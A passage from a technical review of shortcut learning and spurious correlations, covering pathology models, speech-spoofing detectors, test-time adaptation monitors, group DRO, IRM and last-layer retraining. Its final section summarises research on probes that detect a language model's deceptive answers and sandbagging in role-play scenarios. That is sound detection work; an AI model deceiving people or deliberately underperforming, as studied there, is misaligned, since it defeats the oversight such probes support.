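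| Model | Robustness Index | Correct match across stains | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 → 0.84 | 70% → 90% | 0.649 → 0.687 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.60 → 0.89 | 68% → 91% | 0.660 → 0.678 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 → 0.91 | 76% → 91% | 0.675 → 0.698 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 → 0.91 | 70% → 90% | 0.679 → 0.688 |

The researchers used the Robustness Index to decide when to stop training, so the reported gains on that index are somewhat inflated. The AUC gains do not have this problem. But accuracy on one patch-classification dataset fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points in those 20. The fine-tuned models may have lost either a shortcut that helped on that dataset or useful biological information.

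A similar project, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), raised the average index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and also improved their performance on other tasks.

### When the link between hospital and disease changes

The evidence that fine-tuned models would stay accurate if the link between hospital and disease changed is indirect. Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on the embeddings of their 20 models while strengthening that link in the training data. Models with a higher Robustness Index kept more of their accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.92 across three benchmarks. This fits the linear model of Puli and colleagues, in which training favours the shortcut partly because its scale is larger than the stable feature's. Weakening the hospital signal relative to the tissue signal should make the classifier rely less on the hospital, even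 if the hospital remains identifiable.

A classifier can still fail when its foundation model has a high index. Virchow2 scored 0.77 in the study by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, but they also report that the foundation models' AUC fell to nearly zero when the link between hospital and label was completely reversed. When that link is complete in training, the hospital predicts the label as well as the tissue does, so even a weak hospital signature can mislead the classifier.

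GLMP, by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, achieves the best direct result by replacing the image with words. It sorts a slide's patches into ten groups and prompts a general-purpose AI model to describe the tissue in each group without mentioning stain or brightness. A text encoder then turns the descriptions into embeddings. A linear classifier using these embeddings could identify which CAMELYON16 hospital a slide came from only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a prompt that also covered stain and other technical features, accuracy rose to 73%.

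On CAMELYON16, GLMP's tumour classification stayed nearly perfect when the link reversed completely. On lung slides from three sites, its AUC fell, but it was the only method to stay above 0.5. GLMP had an advantage over the other models because its descriptions draw on patches from the whole slide. In the CAMELYON16 test, all tumour patches came from slides with cancer and all normal patches from slides without it, so information from elsewhere on the slide could help classify a patch.

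## How to tell a repair from a masked failure

Both a repair and a masked failure can raise accuracy on the target data. The most direct way to tell them apart is an intervention test, which changes only the suspected cue and checks whether the prediction changes. Two other checks need less control over the inputs. A baseline given only the cue shows whether a test set can reveal dependence on it. Monitoring during use can show that a fix has stopped working, but it usually tracks only average error.

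### Changing the cue and leaving the rest alone

In ColoredMNIST, reversing the answers of a colour-only classifier raises its accuracy in the test environment from 10% to 90%. Swapping the colour of every image changes all of this classifier's predictions, before and after the reversal, but none of a digit-only classifier's predictions. The swap therefore shows that the reversed classifier still depends on colour despite its 90% accuracy, and it requires no labels.

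After a fix, engineers should run the edited images through the whole system. With input adaptation, they should edit the raw image before the rewriting step. With test-time adaptation, they should freeze the updated model first, or the edited images will change the model too.

A model can pass the test for one cue and still depend on another. Alavi cites earlier proofs that a model depends only on stable features if its predictions stay the same under a set of edits that covers every shortcut. Training data alone is not enough to determine such a set, because two causal models can fit the same data but differ in which feature is stable.

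### Silence in fake speech

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, tested classifiers that distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. Their causal graph begins with whatever produced the speech, either a human vocal tract or a computer program. This determines the true label and leaves two kinds of trace in the recording:

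- Intrinsic artifacts, such as phase errors, come from the synthesis itself and are the stable features.
- Idiosyncratic artifacts, such as unusual amounts of silence, come from incidental choices in how someone prepared the recordings.

The transmission channel, such as a phone codec, also affects the recording but has no link to the label. If the mix of channels changes, almost any model gets worse, and Rubio and colleagues call this domain shift. A shortcut failure affects only some models, because it requires both an idiosyncratic artifact that correlates with the label in training and a model whose internal representation varies with that artifact even when the intrinsic artifacts stay the same.

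Their procedure has three steps:

1. Measure 11 acoustic properties of each recording, and find those that separate real from fake speech in training but not in later test sets.
2. Edit the test recordings, for example by adding four seconds of silence or noise before or after the speech.
3. Compare the detection cost, a weighted combination of the two error rates, before and after the edit at the same decision threshold.

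The first step pointed to silence, which separated the classes well in the ASVspoof 2019 benchmark, less well in the 2021 edition and hardly at all in the ASVspoof 5 test data, where the designers had trimmed the silence.

The table gives costs on the 2019 test set, calculated from the relative changes Rubio and colleagues report. All four models have the same design. "Noise" augmentation distorts the training recordings, while "broad" augmentation also trims silence and simulates rooms and codecs.

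| Augmentation, training data | Unedited | Silence before fakes | Silence after fakes | Noise before all recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 2019 | 0.004 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Noise, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 0.006 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Broad, 2019 | 0.203 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Broad, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.91 |

The first model depended heavily on silence. Adding silence to the real recordings as well made almost no further difference, so nearly all the new errors were fakes that the model accepted as real. The models process only about four seconds of audio, so silence at the start may have displaced some of the speech. Silence at the end is less likely to have done so, and it still raised the cost to 0.18.

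The costs suggest that broad augmentation reduced the dependence on silence, although Rubio and colleagues conclude that it removed the dependence fully. Silence before the fakes still raised the third model's cost by 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the first. The fourth model did very badly when every recording began with noise, perhaps because it had become sensitive to background energy. Broad augmentation also made the models much less accurate on unedited recordings, as Rubio and colleagues acknowledge.

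Relative changes can be misleading when the starting costs differ this much. Noise before the fakes raised the first model's cost by a factor of 67 on the 2019 test set but by only 67% on the 2021 set. Most of that difference comes from the starting cost, which was 0.004 on the 2019 set and 0.302 on the 2021 set. The absolute rises were similar, at 0.26 and 0.20.

By contrast, the GSM phone codec raised the cost by similar amounts for the first and third models (81% and 68%), which Rubio and colleagues treat as a sign of domain shift. But two models that share a shortcut would also get worse by similar amounts, so comparing models cannot replace editing the cue.

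The edit must also leave the stable features intact. Removing all sound below 2 kHz from every recording sharply raised every model's cost. That range contains genuine evidence of synthesis, so the increase is not evidence that the models relied on a shortcut.

### Edits that need a generative model

Adding silence is easy, but changing the angle of an X-ray requires a model that can redraw the image. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) present one called RadCF in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. It converts a scan into a noise-like code that excludes chosen attributes, such as the direction of the beam, then changes one attribute and generates a new scan from the same code.

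Changing the view in scans revealed a shortcut in a disease classifier that was not apparent from its accuracy. The predictions changed more when the researchers had linked view and diagnosis more strongly in training, while a random control stayed flat. Such a control is necessary because the edits are imperfect. After a change of view, a separate classifier recognised the new view in 99.6% of scans but recovered the original label for fluid around the lungs in only 73%. Some of those errors may be the separate classifier's own, but an edit that alters signs of the disease would also change the predictions of a model without a shortcut.

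*UNMASK* (2026) describes a similar test for text classifiers. It first looks for features, such as a particular phrase, that occur with too many predictions of one label. It then removes the feature from each text, using a program to confirm that it is gone and a separate language model to check whether the meaning is unchanged. The feature counts as a shortcut only if removing it lowers the probability of the suspect label by more than a set amount and the drop is statistically significant.

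### A baseline that sees only the cue

When nobody can edit the cue cleanly, an easy alternative is to train a classifier on the cue alone. If it scores as well as the full model, a high score on that test set is no evidence that the full model uses anything else. For example, a classifier trained on colour alone in the ColoredMNIST test environment reaches 90% there, so an adapted model that scores 90% may have learned nothing about digits.

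Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, applied this check to a popular collection of 21,417 real and 23,481 fake news articles. All the real articles come from Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. A classifier that saw only each article's subject category was right every time, because real and fake articles share no categories.

The result shows that the two classes differ in source as well as in truthfulness. It does not establish that classifiers use the category, because most classifiers for this collection take the text as input. Verma therefore removed the category, the Reuters tag (present in 99.2% of real articles) and duplicates, which had caused 19% of the test articles to appear in the training set too. A simple word-based classifier still had an F1 score of 0.981, where F1 combines the share of flagged articles that are fake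 with the share of fakes that the classifier flags. Deleting the 1,000 most informative words lowered it only to 0.926. The remaining cue is a whole style of writing, including newswire attributions and picture credits, which would be very hard to edit out.

### How much of the collapse is class frequency

Verma then trained on some subject categories and tested on others. The table covers the best word-based classifier. The false-alarm rates follow from the other published figures.

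| Test articles | Share fake | Fakes flagged | Real articles flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 46.1% | 98.8% | 0.6% | 0.991 |
| Unseen topics | 11.9% | 95.0% | 5.5% | 0.807 |
| Unseen topics, resampled | 46.1% | 95.0% | 5.5% | 0.943 |
| Later articles | 11.3% | 98.8% | 0.4% | 0.977 |

Resampling the unseen topics to restore the original share of fakes recovers 13.6 of the 18.4 points lost. Verma concludes that most of the collapse comes from class frequencies and a badly placed decision threshold. But fakes are just as rare among the later articles, where F1 is still 0.977. A lower share of fakes does little harm when false alarms are rare. On unseen topics, the false-alarm rate was more than nine times as high, and having so many real articles magnified its effect. Most of the drop therefore comes from the lower share of fakes and the higher false-alarm rate together,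 and how much is attributed to each depends on which is undone first.

Average precision depends on class frequencies, since for a random ranking it equals the share of fakes. Yet Verma also treats a 5.2-point fall in average precision as a loss that class frequencies cannot explain. The probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real article does not depend on class frequencies, and it fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9872. The classifier still ranked articles well, but its threshold no longer suited them.

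A pretrained language model, DistilBERT, did better on the random split (0.999) and much worse on unseen topics (0.259), where it flagged about 77% of real articles. Resampling raised the unseen-topic score only to 0.689. The model scored 0.9995 on validation articles from the training topics, so ordinary validation would not have revealed the failure.

Both kinds of model failed on LIAR, a separate collection of 1,267 fact-checked political statements. No model of either kind was as accurate as labelling every statement real. LIAR's statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the news articles, which may explain part of this failure.

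### Monitoring error without target labels

Intervention tests and cue-only baselines examine a model at one moment, but test-time adaptation keeps changing the model. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed an alarm for this setting. It tracks the running error, the average error over all batches so far, with each batch's error measured on the version of the model that made its predictions.

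The method calls a prediction uncertain if the probability of the chosen class falls below a threshold. For any batch,

error = P(uncertain) − P(uncertain and right) + P(confident and wrong)

Only the first term on the right is observable without labels. Schirmer and colleagues assume that, averaged over the target batches,

P(uncertain and right) ≤ P_source(uncertain and right) + P(confident and wrong)

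Substituting this into the equation gives a lower bound:

running error ≥ average P(uncertain) − P_source(uncertain and right)

The method computes the last term from 1,000 labelled source examples. It also resets the threshold on these examples after every update, because adaptation methods such as Tent steadily raise the model's confidence. It raises an alarm when the bound, minus a margin for sampling error, exceeds the source error plus its own margin and a tolerance of usually five percentage points. If the assumption holds and the inputs are independent, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, 20% in the experiments.

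The alarm worked correctly on four test streams with several adaptation methods. It stayed silent on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. It went off on old yearbook portraits and, within 25 batches, on severely noisy photographs. It also detected when a model had collapsed into predicting a single class because the learning rate was too high. For methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty gave too loose a bound, and distance from the nearest class template worked better.

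The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. Confident errors make the assumption easier to satisfy, but they also push the true error further above the bound. In the two-bit ColoredMNIST, where the correlation changes, the best source classifier follows the colour, which is 90% reliable, compared with 75% for the digit. The classifier is less confident in the 30% of images where the colour and digit values differ. It is right on three-quarters of those, so the last term of the bound is 22.5%.

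- If the colour's agreement drops to 10%, the values differ in 70% of images. The bound is 70% − 22.5% = 47.5%, far above the limit of 15%, so the alarm goes off. The true error is 90%.
- If the digit becomes 90% reliable and the colour 75% reliable, the values still differ in 30% of images. The bound is 7.5% and the alarm stays silent, although the error has risen from 10% to 25%.

The assumption holds in both cases. The monitor also tracks only average error, so it would miss a case like Tent on Waterbirds, where average accuracy rose while worst-group accuracy fell.

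Guarantees of this kind can fail if the observations are not independent. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) studied a different monitor, for forecasting models that adapt to newly revealed labels. Successive forecasts covered overlapping periods, so they shared labels. In a simulation where nothing was wrong, reusing these labels raised the number of runs with a false alarm from two or three out of 60 to 58 or 59.

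A few target labels can reveal harm that unlabelled inputs cannot. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several fixed sets of predictions for each batch and requests labels mainly where they disagree. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, one adaptation method scored 22.6% when images arrived grouped by class, while the unadapted model scored 50.9%. Using the labels to choose between the available predictions gave 51.3%. This selection prevents a harmful update, but the chosen predictions may still depend on a spurious cue.

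### Confidence after adaptation

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between the two. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* found that a network's calibration error tripled between the start and end of adaptation with Tent on noisy CIFAR-10-C photographs. The error grew because the network became overconfident, which is a natural result of minimising entropy, as Tent does.

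The usual correction rescales all confidences by one factor fitted to source data. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 corrected this way still had calibration errors of 13 to 24 points across five adaptation methods. The paper's method, SICL, reduced them to between 7 and 10 points. SICL makes 20 copies of an image's early features with a different style and uses the share of copies that leave the prediction unchanged as the confidence. It then lowers this confidence if the prediction also stays the same when the content is distorted.

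SICL is therefore a small intervention test on each image, but it tests only the cues that its style changes affect. Good calibration is not evidence of a repair either, because the reversed colour classifier could report 90% confidence in the ColoredMNIST test environment and be right 90% of the time while still ignoring the digit.

### When adaptation makes accuracy easier to predict

Adaptation can also make a model's accuracy on the target data easier to estimate. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured how closely the source and target accuracies of many networks follow a straight line. On Camelyon17, R² was 0.33 without adaptation and 0.97 after adaptation with Tent.

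When models' source and target accuracies fall close to a line, engineers can estimate target accuracy without target labels. Measuring how often two models agree on images requires no labels, and across pairs of models, source and target agreement usually follow the same line as accuracy. On Camelyon17, R² for agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.97. Engineers can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. Tent reduced the average error of these estimates from 12.9 points to 2.3.

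Kim and colleagues explain the tighter line with a result for linear classifiers and bell-shaped classes. Suppose the shift multiplies the distance between the class means by α and the spread within each class by γ, without changing any directions. Then

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy)

With α/γ = 0.75, a source accuracy of 95% becomes 89%, and 85% becomes 78%. On noisy CIFAR-10-C images, Tent brought networks close to this condition. The average similarity in direction between source and target class means rose from 0.69 to 0.99, where 1 means the same direction.

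Adaptation can make models follow the line more closely without bringing their accuracy on shifted data closer to their accuracy on source data. On one type of ImageNet-C noise, adapted models followed the line closely but were still about 40 percentage points less accurate than on the source data. The line also tightened less for T3A, which adapts only the final layer and had helped the worst Waterbirds group.

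These results partly answer the objection that adaptation settings can't be chosen without target labels. On Camelyon17, choosing the settings with the highest source accuracy gave a target accuracy within 0.6 points of the best on average, while choosing those with the lowest entropy fell 32 points short of the best. The source-accuracy rule was less reliable on ImageNet-C, where it led to a learning rate that lost 9.7 points.

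A tight line describes average accuracy, and the OODSelect results suggest that the models with the highest averages can do worst on images where the cue misleads. Agreement between models can also fail to reveal a shortcut they all share. Two networks that classify ColoredMNIST images by colour agree on every image, even as their accuracy falls from 90% on the source to 10% on the target.

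## Fixes that use labels, group information or new variables

Input-side fixes must assume which features are stable, because unlabelled inputs are not enough to identify them. Other methods get this information from people, who label the spurious feature, divide the training data into environments or label a few target examples. On Waterbirds, the best of these methods raise worst-group accuracy from about 70% to more than 90%, while the best test-time adaptation methods reach 72% to 78%.

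### Minimising the worst group's loss

The 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set have little effect on the average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, instead minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max over groups g of (1/n_g) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the highest group loss. A low worst-group loss therefore protects against any change in the correlation between bird and background, provided the images within each group stay the same. The method needs a group label for every training image, but it does not need group labels when the classifier is in use.

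The algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats three steps:

1. Take a training example and raise its group's weight, by more if the loss is large.
2. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
3. Update the network, multiplying the example's loss by its group's weight.

This objective has little effect if the network can memorise its training data, because the loss then approaches zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with strong regularisation, meaning restrictions that prevent a perfect fit. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds test images.

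| Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Weight penalty 10,000 times larger | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |

Regularisation makes ordinary training worse, because a network that cannot fit every example reaches the lowest average loss by misclassifying the rare ones.

Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. With the large penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings reached 91.4%. Average accuracy was 93.5%, compared with 97.0% for ordinary training.

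A simpler way to use the same labels is to sample every group equally often. This reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, but on MultiNLI's sentence pairs it scored 64.8%, below ordinary training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%).

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires less specific information. Someone must divide the training data into environments, such as hospitals or years, in which the spurious correlation has different strengths, but nobody has to identify the cue. The method looks for a representation of the input on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues approximate this by minimising

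Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)²]

Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, w is a number that multiplies the classifier's output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the slope is not zero, rescaling the output would lower the loss in that environment, so the classifier is not the best one there.

ColoredMNIST is a useful example of how the penalty works. The label, digit and colour are each coded as +1 or −1, and a model with squared loss predicts the label as c times the colour. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, so the best c is 0.6 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The only value with zero slope in both is c = 0, which ignores the image. If the model instead predicts the label as c times the digit, c = 0.5 is best in both environments and has no penalty, because the digit agrees with the label 75% of the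 time in each.

The theoretical guarantee covers only linear models, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear ones. For inputs with d dimensions and a representation with r, the guarantee requires more than d − r + d/r environments, or more than seven if d = 10 and r = 5. In their experiments, two or three were often enough.

The penalty can also be zero for a rule that still uses the spurious feature, a problem Kamath and colleagues studied. In their example, the digit is the stronger cue, agreeing with the label 90% of the time, against 80% and 75% for the colour. A rule that multiplies the digit by 0.956 when digit and colour match and by 0.294 when they differ has zero slope, and so zero penalty, however reliable the colour is. With half the squared error as the loss, this rule has a training loss of 0.16, against 0.18 for the best digit-only rule, so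 it scores better under IRM. If the colour's agreement falls to 10%, the rule's loss rises to 0.38. Its predictions still follow the digit, so only its confidence is wrong, as with ordinary training in this example. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on such data, IRM did not find the digit-only solution but did no worse than ordinary training.

IRM can also fail because of how the environments are chosen. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested it on coloured digits with two colours per label, dividing the data into environments in two ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training either time, while removing the colour from the images worked perfectly. If each label had its own two colours, as the description suggests, colour predicted the label equally well in every environment, so IRM could not identify it as spurious.

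IRM's penalty also has little effect on Waterbirds once the network memorises the training images. The bird determines the label, so such a network has almost no loss in any environment, and the slopes that IRM penalises are close to zero too.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the features from the layers before it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed replacing only this layer, a method they call deep feature reweighting (DFR):

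1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Collect a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group, preferably ones the network has not trained on.
3. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to this set, keeping all earlier layers fixed. The objective is the average loss plus a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs group labels only for the small set used to retrain the last layer. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues drew this set from the 1,199 validation images, and worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. With DFR, worst-group accuracy also rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments.

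A new last layer can only use features that the network already computes, so the network must have learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the backgrounds of test images with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ordinary networks that were not retrained.

| Share of training images with the usual background | Normal test images | Grey backgrounds |
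|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without any birds on unusual backgrounds could classify the birds once the background was removed. The fault is therefore mostly in how the last layer weights the features. A network's score on a Waterbirds image was also close to the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. For example, if a waterbird on land gets +1 for the bird and −2 for the background, the total is −1 and the prediction is wrong. If retraining reduces the background's contribution to −0.2, the total is +0.8 and the prediction is correct.

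These networks had already trained on ImageNet and may have learned useful bird features there, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on images with a digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The object determined the label, and the digit matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. With a 95% or 99% match, a new last layer could identify the object almost as accurately as a network trained on the object alone. With a perfect match, this still worked when the object was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. So networks often learn the stable feature, but a simple enough shortcut can stop them from learning it well.

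Reweighting also has limits on ordinary photographs. A standard ImageNet network classified objects by shape in 21.4% of images where shape and texture conflicted. Retraining only its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while a whole network trained on those images reached 81.4%.

In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) reproduced the Waterbirds result, with an increase from 72.9% to 92.6%. They also applied DFR to photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. They filled the missing group by pasting patches onto malignant images.

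| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The new layer still used some features that responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present. Reweighting cannot separate two cues that share a feature. The very high accuracy on malignant images with patches is also suspicious. If pasted patches look different from real ones, the balanced set may have introduced a new shortcut.

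Useful information can also disappear before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers, which improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

### How the methods compare

Results for the same method vary between studies. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) reports another set of results. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

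| Study | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | – | 91.4% | – |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | – | – | 92.9% |
| Le and colleagues | 72.9% | – | – | 92.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | 69.1% | 74.5% | 78.6% | 91.0% |
| *Causal Logit Perturbation* | – | 75.6% | 90.6% | – |

Last-layer retraining is the most consistent of these fixes. Group DRO can do almost as well, but its results depend heavily on the settings, as the regularisation experiments also showed. IRM gains only about five points over ordinary training in the one study that reports both. Puli and colleagues reached 78.7% with margin control, which uses no group labels.

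These methods also depend on having examples from every relevant group. *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) kept one of the four Waterbirds groups out of training and tested on it. Group DRO scored 47.9% and IRM 48.8%, compared with 54.8% for ordinary training. Group labels can also miss cues in the images. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* (Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the annotations in standard benchmarks miss some of the spurious correlations in the data.

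### When exceptions are very scarce

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens with very little data. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with only eight in each minority group, and their validation sets had two per minority group. They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each dataset and then tried to correct it with group DRO, last-layer retraining or one of three newer methods:

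- Direction removal (P-ClArC) finds the direction in the network's internal features along which the cue varies, then removes it.
- A direction penalty (RR-ClArC) trains the network further so that its output becomes less sensitive to that direction.
- Checked edits (CFKD) alter each image until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher, such as a human expert, then judges whether the correct label changed too. If it did not, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

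The table gives worst-group accuracy on five of the nine datasets. The cue is background brightness for the squares, a watermark for smiling, gender for blond hair and the hospital for Camelyon17. The follicle images show ovarian tissue, and the task is to judge maturity, with size as the cue.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Last layer | Group DRO | Direction removed | Direction penalty | Checked edits |
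|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Last-layer retraining did much worse here than on Waterbirds, except on the follicles. For the other datasets, the balanced set contained only 32 images, all of which the network had already seen in training. The network usually classified them perfectly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. The follicle set was larger, with 93 images per group, and the network got 18% of them wrong before retraining. Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data, but they acknowledge that this probably put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage.

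Checked edits had the highest average accuracy over the four groups on six of the nine datasets. The method needs no group labels, but it uses a lot of other information. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, and it evaluated four edited versions of each image, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images. The comparison therefore does not show that checked edits would be more accurate than the other methods if all of them had the same information.

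Choosing settings was unreliable for all the methods that relied on validation group accuracy, because a group of two images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. Finding the groups automatically was also difficult. Delzer and Bender tried clustering heat maps of the image regions that affected each prediction, which worked well for the squares. But in one minority group of the smiling data, only 20% of the assigned cue labels were right, and for blond hair they found no usable groups. Someone who does not already know the cue may therefore be unable to use most of these methods.

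### A few labels from the target

Under concept shift, even perfect group labels may not help, because they describe only the source data. One remedy is to add the missing variable, as Liu and colleagues did with English proficiency for California and Puerto Rico. Another is to label some examples from the target data.

Zeng and colleagues tested the second remedy on their 7,650 pairs of US states and census tasks. They turned each person's record into a short text, which a language model converted into a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained a small neural network to predict the outcome from these numbers in the source state, then trained it further on 32 labelled people from the target state.

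On the task of predicting public health insurance, extra training on labelled target examples raised performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points over 2,550 pairs, and by 5.4 points in the 500 pairs with the worst shifts. A few labels therefore help most where concept shift is large. These figures probably understate the value of target labels, because the models without extra training had also used 32 labelled target examples to choose their settings. On two of the three tasks, splitting 64 labels evenly between training and choosing settings worked better than using all 64 to choose settings.

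The method of updating the network made little difference. Adding background from Wikipedia about each state raised the average score on the insurance task by another 1.4 points.

Thirty-two labels are too few to confirm an improvement in a single state. If a model is 80% accurate, an accuracy estimate from 32 people has a standard error of about seven points, which is larger than the average gain even in the worst pairs. The adapted model also follows the target's current relationship between inputs and labels, so it may need new labels if that relationship changes again.

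### Choosing directions for a deception probe

The distinction between having a feature and weighting it correctly also matters for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used role-playing scenarios to train probes to distinguish deceptive from honest responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The three test sets covered a report about insider trading, a later confirmation of that report, and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

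They averaged one layer's activations over each response and used principal component analysis to find the 100 directions along which the training examples varied most. They then compared probes that could use different sets of directions. The table gives each probe's AUC.

| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-playing, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-playing, directions chosen by an AI judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
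| Trained on role-playing, directions chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target, 100 directions | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the activations contained the necessary information. The row above it shows that about 14 well-chosen directions are enough for a probe whose weights come only from role-playing data. But choosing those directions required labelled target examples, so this result is an upper limit rather than a practical method. On the insider trading confirmations, the original probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

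Yoo and Skapars could not tell from the training data alone which directions to keep. Keeping those with the most influence on the original probe hardly changed performance. They therefore gave another language model the eight training examples with the highest values along each direction and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated how likely it was to carry over to other situations. Keeping the 19 directions with the highest rating in two separate runs closed 78% of the gap to the upper limit on the insider trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging. Keeping the 19 directions with the most variation did much worse on both.

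Restricting the probe restored most of the lost performance on one test but little on the other. The judge had no target data, but it supplied outside knowledge about which contrasts were likely to be stable, as a person does when labelling a spurious feature. The study covers one language model and one training set. Yoo and Skapars did not change the activations along the chosen directions to test whether the judge's descriptions were correct.
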